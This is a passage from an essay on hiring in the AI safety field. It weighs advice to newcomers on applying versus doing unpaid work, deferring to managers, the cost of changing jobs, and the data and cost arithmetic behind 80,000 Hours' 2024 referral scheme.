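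Some people who have been rejected many times now tell newcomers to stop applying and start working. They argue that applying teaches people to look competent when they could be building skills, and that anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years doesn't have time to wait for next year's round. They suggest choosing a risk, finding out who works on it, and offering those people specific help for free. Someone who does this well may later get a job from people who have seen their work.

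The last point is plausible. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that he has to check a stranger from scratch, whereas with someone he knows "it's just so much easier". This is hard on outsiders, but it means useful work can help an applicant more than another polished cover letter.

However, working for free for months requires savings, and people with children or student loans often have none to spare. Unpaid work is also more difficult in policy than in research, because a newcomer who lobbies a legislator with a badly worded proposal could make the next person's job harder, while an engineer whose experiment fails has mostly wasted her own time. Dana can still draft comments on a bill in the evenings and ask an experienced lawyer to criticise them before she sends them.

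Reardon's view lies somewhere in between. He thinks people can contribute without being hired, but he hasn't told them to stop applying, and he got his job at LawAI through a hiring round. How much to apply depends largely on how long each application takes. Ten 20-minute forms take a little over three hours, so there is no reason to skip any of them. Ten applications that each require two days of test work take a month, and someone with a poor chance at all ten could probably finish a small project in that time instead. Test work can still be useful, though, because it shows applicants what the job is like.

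### The "talent bottleneck"

Rejected applicants also complain that the field misled them. They heard that AI safety had a talent bottleneck, a shortage of people that was holding it back, and some changed degrees or careers as a result. Then they had to compete with dozens of others for an unpaid place or a short fellowship.

80,000 Hours' *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, a set of slides by one of its advisors, says that job seekers often struggle to find work while organisations sometimes struggle to hire. One of its tentative explanations is that the community lacks certain kinds of talent. LawAI seems to be in this position. It has more applicants than it can give feedback to, but it still pays $1,000 to eligible people who refer a candidate it accepts, which suggests it isn't sure that the right people are already applying.

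The advisors in 2023 specifically wanted more senior people who could mentor others and create openings. Each mentor can take only a few beginners, so a shortage of mentors makes it harder for beginners to get in. Telling a 22-year-old that the field needs people is therefore true but doesn't help her, though a mid-career lawyer or research manager might reasonably take it as an invitation.

Reardon now describes the shortage differently. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, he writes that "we're still fundamentally bottlenecked on good ideas", and that filling jobs doesn't fix this, though helping smart people think for themselves might. He was writing about effective altruism as a whole, and the claim also fits NEST's "ideas-first" approach. Someone with a good idea who needs a salary still has to find an employer or funder to back it.

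The complaint seems fair when recruiters talk about a bottleneck without saying what kind of person is missing. Before Dana gives up her salary, she could ask two or three organisations which role they last failed to fill and what the job required that their applicants couldn't do.

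## After being hired, and where new people come from

Reardon thought he had mishandled a disagreement with his manager. In the farewell episode from 80,000 Hours, Koehler asked what he would now tell listeners who disagree with their managers.

### Putting the manager's vision first

Reardon said that in the short run a new employee's success depends on her manager's success, because the manager will vouch for her and back whatever she wants to do next. So for the first year to eighteen months, the employee should set her own ideas aside and carry out the manager's plan as well as she can. He thought that people who do this get the most done and the most credit, and that their objections count for much more afterwards. They also learn from the inside how the plan works.

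Suppose a think tank hires Dana, and her manager wants to spend the year on state bills, while she thinks federal agencies matter more. Reardon would have her work hard on the state bills and reopen the question in her second year, when she has written some good drafts. He was talking about disagreements over direction, though. If Dana spots a loophole in a draft, she should say so the same day, because the think tank pays her to find loopholes.

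Koehler thought this was probably good advice for someone new. The manager usually had a plan and hired the newcomer to carry it out, and the newcomer may not understand the work well enough to talk the manager out of it. The advice fits less well when someone has done a job for years and a new manager arrives. Conor Barnes, who hosted the episode, thought it depended on the job. A strategist who hires a second strategist wants someone to argue with, but Barnes had joined 80,000 Hours as a software engineer to do whatever his manager needed. He took on more over time and now runs its job board with very little interference.

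Reardon worried about his own advice because "you become the person you act as day in and day out". Someone who defers to her boss for tactical reasons may end up adopting the boss's entire vision, and it isn't clear in advance which of them is right. His remedy was to set aside the service mentality for a day every month or quarter and write down how he would ideally do things.

Koehler found this "weirdly uncooperative". She thought a good manager tries to develop an employee's ideas, and so should read those documents and argue about them, even if the two never agree. Reardon accepted that the manager should know what was in them, but he had mostly been thinking of cases where the two can't resolve their disagreement. He still thought that at some point the employee has to stop arguing, do what the manager or the process has decided, and feel good about it, which he called "a really hard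 trick".

Koehler also suggested weighing how much better your plan is against the harm of constantly fighting for it. An employee who wants a slightly improved version of the manager's plan may be right and still do more harm than good by arguing for it. If her plan is much better, she should probably push for it.

The evidence for Reardon's rule is weak. He inferred it from having done the opposite, and nobody can know whether deferring to Hutchinson would have worked. The one success story in the conversation is Barnes, but he said he and his manager still agree about almost everything, so he can't have had much to suppress. The rule also assumes that both people stay. By mid-2025, as 80,000 Hours reported in its review of the previous two and a half years, Hutchinson was moving to run the podcast and Porteous was about to take over the advising team. An employee who had spent a year earning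 Hutchinson's trust would have had to earn some of it again from Porteous. A ten-week fellowship ends before that kind of trust becomes useful, so a fellow might as well say what she thinks, politely, from the start.

### Sticky jobs and the cost of leaving them

Reardon's doubts about hiring rounds have some support. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and noted that even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. If the correlation is 0.5, and scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π, or two times in three. Finalists usually score close together, so for them the odds are nearer to even.

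A job offer is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems. Koehler pointed out that employers want the person to accept. An employer who privately sees a 30% chance that a new hire will "flame out" has little reason to mention it. Once the person is hired, the job becomes "sticky", as Reardon put it, and neither side may notice that someone else would do it better. He said that in much of his advising he tried to make people more aware of whether they were in the right place.

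Barnes replied that this leaves out the cost of switching to someone else. There probably is someone better for most jobs, but the employer has to find that person, persuade them to come and train them. In a rough example with invented figures, a replacement who is 25% better at a $100,000 job is worth an extra $25,000 a year. If hiring, training and the slow first months cost $50,000, the employer needs two years to recover the money. If the hiring round is unreliable enough to halve the expected gain, it takes four years, and many people will have left by then.

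People who leave also take unwritten knowledge with them. Hutchinson had told Reardon that losing this knowledge was a real downside of his leaving, because whenever a colleague had an idea, he could recall what happened when the team tried something similar two and a half years earlier. Barnes mentioned a recent forum post praising people who stay put and do a solid job.

Reardon seems right that people can drift along in jobs that don't suit them, but changing jobs has enough drawbacks that the bar for leaving should be fairly high. His advice about managers raises it further, since someone who moves every eighteen months has to keep rebuilding trust and leaves just as it becomes useful. If Dana is merely good at her job and can't name a specific post where she would be much better, she should probably stay.

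### Organisations that hire from one another

Barnes wondered whether people switch so much because organisations compete for the same few candidates. An employee in high demand can put her own growth first, even when this hurts her employer.

Reardon thought it was a serious problem that people go from one very important organisation to another, then on to a third, because each organisation they leave has to run another hiring round. If the new hire came from a job that mattered much less, the field would gain a worker and no important organisation would have to replace one.

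Reardon disliked solutions in which everyone restrains themselves for the sake of everyone else, and he was not asking employers to stop poaching, as Koehler had thought. He preferred that people and organisations "go for broke" on what they think most valuable, with other institutions making the overall system work. Finding new people was the job of 80,000 Hours and similar organisations. Dana therefore has no duty to stay in a job to spare her employer a vacancy.

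This is sensible for individuals, since an employee who turns down a better job does nothing about the shortage that made two employers want her. But it leaves a lot to 80,000 Hours. In 2023 it restarted a headhunting programme, now called sourcing, which gives employers lists of promising candidates. By mid-2025 the programme had carried out 491 searches, and 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements in which it had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. There are probably others. The figures also don't separate newcomers to the field from people who moved within it, and only newcomers would help with the problem Reardon described.

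### The referral scheme

In 2024 Reardon ran a scheme that rewarded people for referring others to the advising service. It counted applications submitted by 6 October, around when he recorded the farewell episode. Anyone could generate a personal link and send it to friends, colleagues or students. In a forum post for 80,000 Hours, he explained that a referral succeeded if the team invited the applicant to a call, the applicant turned up, and the team had never spoken to them before.

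The three people with the most referrals would each win one of ten prizes, and a lottery among everyone else with at least two referrals would decide the other seven. The prize was originally a trip to a professional conference, worth up to $5,000. Reardon had avoided cash because he wanted the spending to relate clearly to the charity's purpose, and because he worried about how cash would look and whether people would game it. One commenter suggested bronze, silver and gold pins. After another objected that many people don't need conference trips, he changed the prize to a $5,000 career grant, which could also pay for things like courses, tuition or coaching.

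The response was poor. A month before the deadline, only 11 people had made two successful referrals, so almost everyone who had qualified was going to win. In a forum post for 80,000 Hours, Reardon took responsibility and wrote that he had "substantially overestimated" his ability to bring the scheme to people's attention.

A commenter who liked the advising service thought the scheme resembled the excesses of effective altruism before FTX collapsed, and asked to see the calculation behind it. Reardon cited his estimate that a first-choice candidate who is 25% better than the next is worth an extra $25,000 a year. At that rate, one person's change of career plan would repay half the scheme's $50,000 cost in a year, and on his higher estimate of $50,000 it might repay all of it. He added that only part of the credit would belong to advising, but that careers last twenty years or more after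 such a change.

He also described a bad case in which ten referrers would bring in two calls each, so the scheme would pay $50,000 for 20 calls, or $2,500 a call. He put that at about seven times the usual cost, which implies a usual cost of roughly $360. He hoped to lower this to two or three times the usual cost within the month, which would have taken about 50 to 70 calls. No final count seems to be public.

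The weak point in his defence is the 25%. It comes from comparing two finalists for a job, and someone whose friend has just sent them a link is far from being a finalist. If one of the 20 callers wins such a job and the call deserves a tenth of the credit, the scheme earns back $5,000 a year on the higher estimate and takes ten years to break even. That wouldn't be a bad investment, but it depends on one real success in 20 calls, and Reardon himself said that the scheme would look bad if it produced too few calls.

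The commenter doubted that the grants would motivate people to refer others, or that the winners would necessarily spend them well. The commenter also thought that highly engaged people would already have applied for advising, and that people who had never heard of 80,000 Hours would probably not be selected. That left people who knew about the free service and had passed it up, and they seemed less likely to change careers because of it.

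Reardon, posting as Mjreard, replied that only around a third of people who attend EA conferences had applied for advising, although a conference costs organisers and participants far more than a call. Many had heard of advising once and forgotten about it. He thought calls made the most difference to people who had done some reading but knew only one or two others in the movement, and that someone who needed a friend to push them a little was "roughly ideal".

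His figure undermines the claim that engaged people have already applied, since two thirds of a fairly engaged group had not. It doesn't show that those people would have gained much from a call, and some had presumably considered one and decided they didn't need it. Another commenter asked whether the scheme would produce new calls or just make the same calls happen sooner. Reardon had already conceded that making a change happen sooner is worth less than causing one.

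By mid-2025, the service's team named staffing, rather than a shortage of applicants, as its main limit on growth, and it had raised its bar for accepting people. According to the 80,000 Hours review, applications rose from 7,949 in 2023 to 9,444 in 2024, while calls fell from 1,507 to 1,317.

### Many applicants and few hires

Interest has grown sharply since Reardon made his diagnosis. LawAI received nearly ten times as many applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025 as in 2024 (LawAI, 2026). Reardon oversaw fellowships and recruiting there, according to LawAI, and may deserve some credit, but other programmes were growing quickly too. Kairos, which runs a mentored research programme called SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of these applications were of lower quality, though the number of good ones had also increased.

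Organisations still struggle to hire. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, the mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He found that technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only those who needed little supervision. Because they couldn't risk a bad hire, they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague who had worked with them.

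This helps explain the pattern Reardon noticed. If hiring rounds predict performance poorly, a careful employer relies on people it already knows about, and most of those work at similar organisations. A career advisor can't do much to change this, because an hour's conversation doesn't show how someone works. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship. Others wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of their fellows, since ordinary academic references are positive about everybody.

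The shortage also depends on the kind of work. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and other fellowships about 300. They thought the field most lacked generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. A research post might attract dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post often drew hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five met the core requirements.

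Those requirements included strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety, so many capable outsiders would have failed them by definition. Kairos and Constellation also announced a residency for generalists in the same post, which gave them a reason to stress the gap. They argued that outsiders do well in finance, law and human resources, but that running programmes takes enough knowledge of the field to spot good opportunities.

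They think the field has enough ideas but too few people to carry them out, whereas Reardon now says that effective altruism is short of good ideas. He is talking about a wider movement, so both views could be right, but a student deciding whether to spend a year reading or running a conference would get opposite advice.

Experienced people have a particularly hard time getting hired. Zurek describes employers choosing between juniors who care about the mission and seniors who don't, and *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* suggests that some skilled applicants don't understand AI safety or fail to show that they do. Employers do want experience, though. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers' main difficulty was finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work on their own.

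Zurek had been in the field for only four months, and she warned that much of her evidence came from a few organisations that publish a lot. She claimed that almost no pools of experienced field builders exist outside the AI safety community. A reader reasonably objected that the environmental movement has been doing this work for well over a century, and that labour, religious and voter-registration movements have trained organisers too. The reader suggested that the field might be looking in the wrong places. The objection supports Reardon's view that somebody should find new people, but it suggests looking well beyond the friends of forum readers, whom his scheme relied on.

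*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey Barnes ran with Benjamin Todd, offers the most encouraging evidence for Dana. Policy experience was among the hardest things for employers to find, and one to three years of it seemed to be plenty. Barnes counted legal work as policy experience, so Dana's years at the firm should help her. Several respondents also thought that, outside technical research, a short course or a fellowship could give someone with relevant experience enough background in AI. If a think tank hires her, her law firm will have to replace her.
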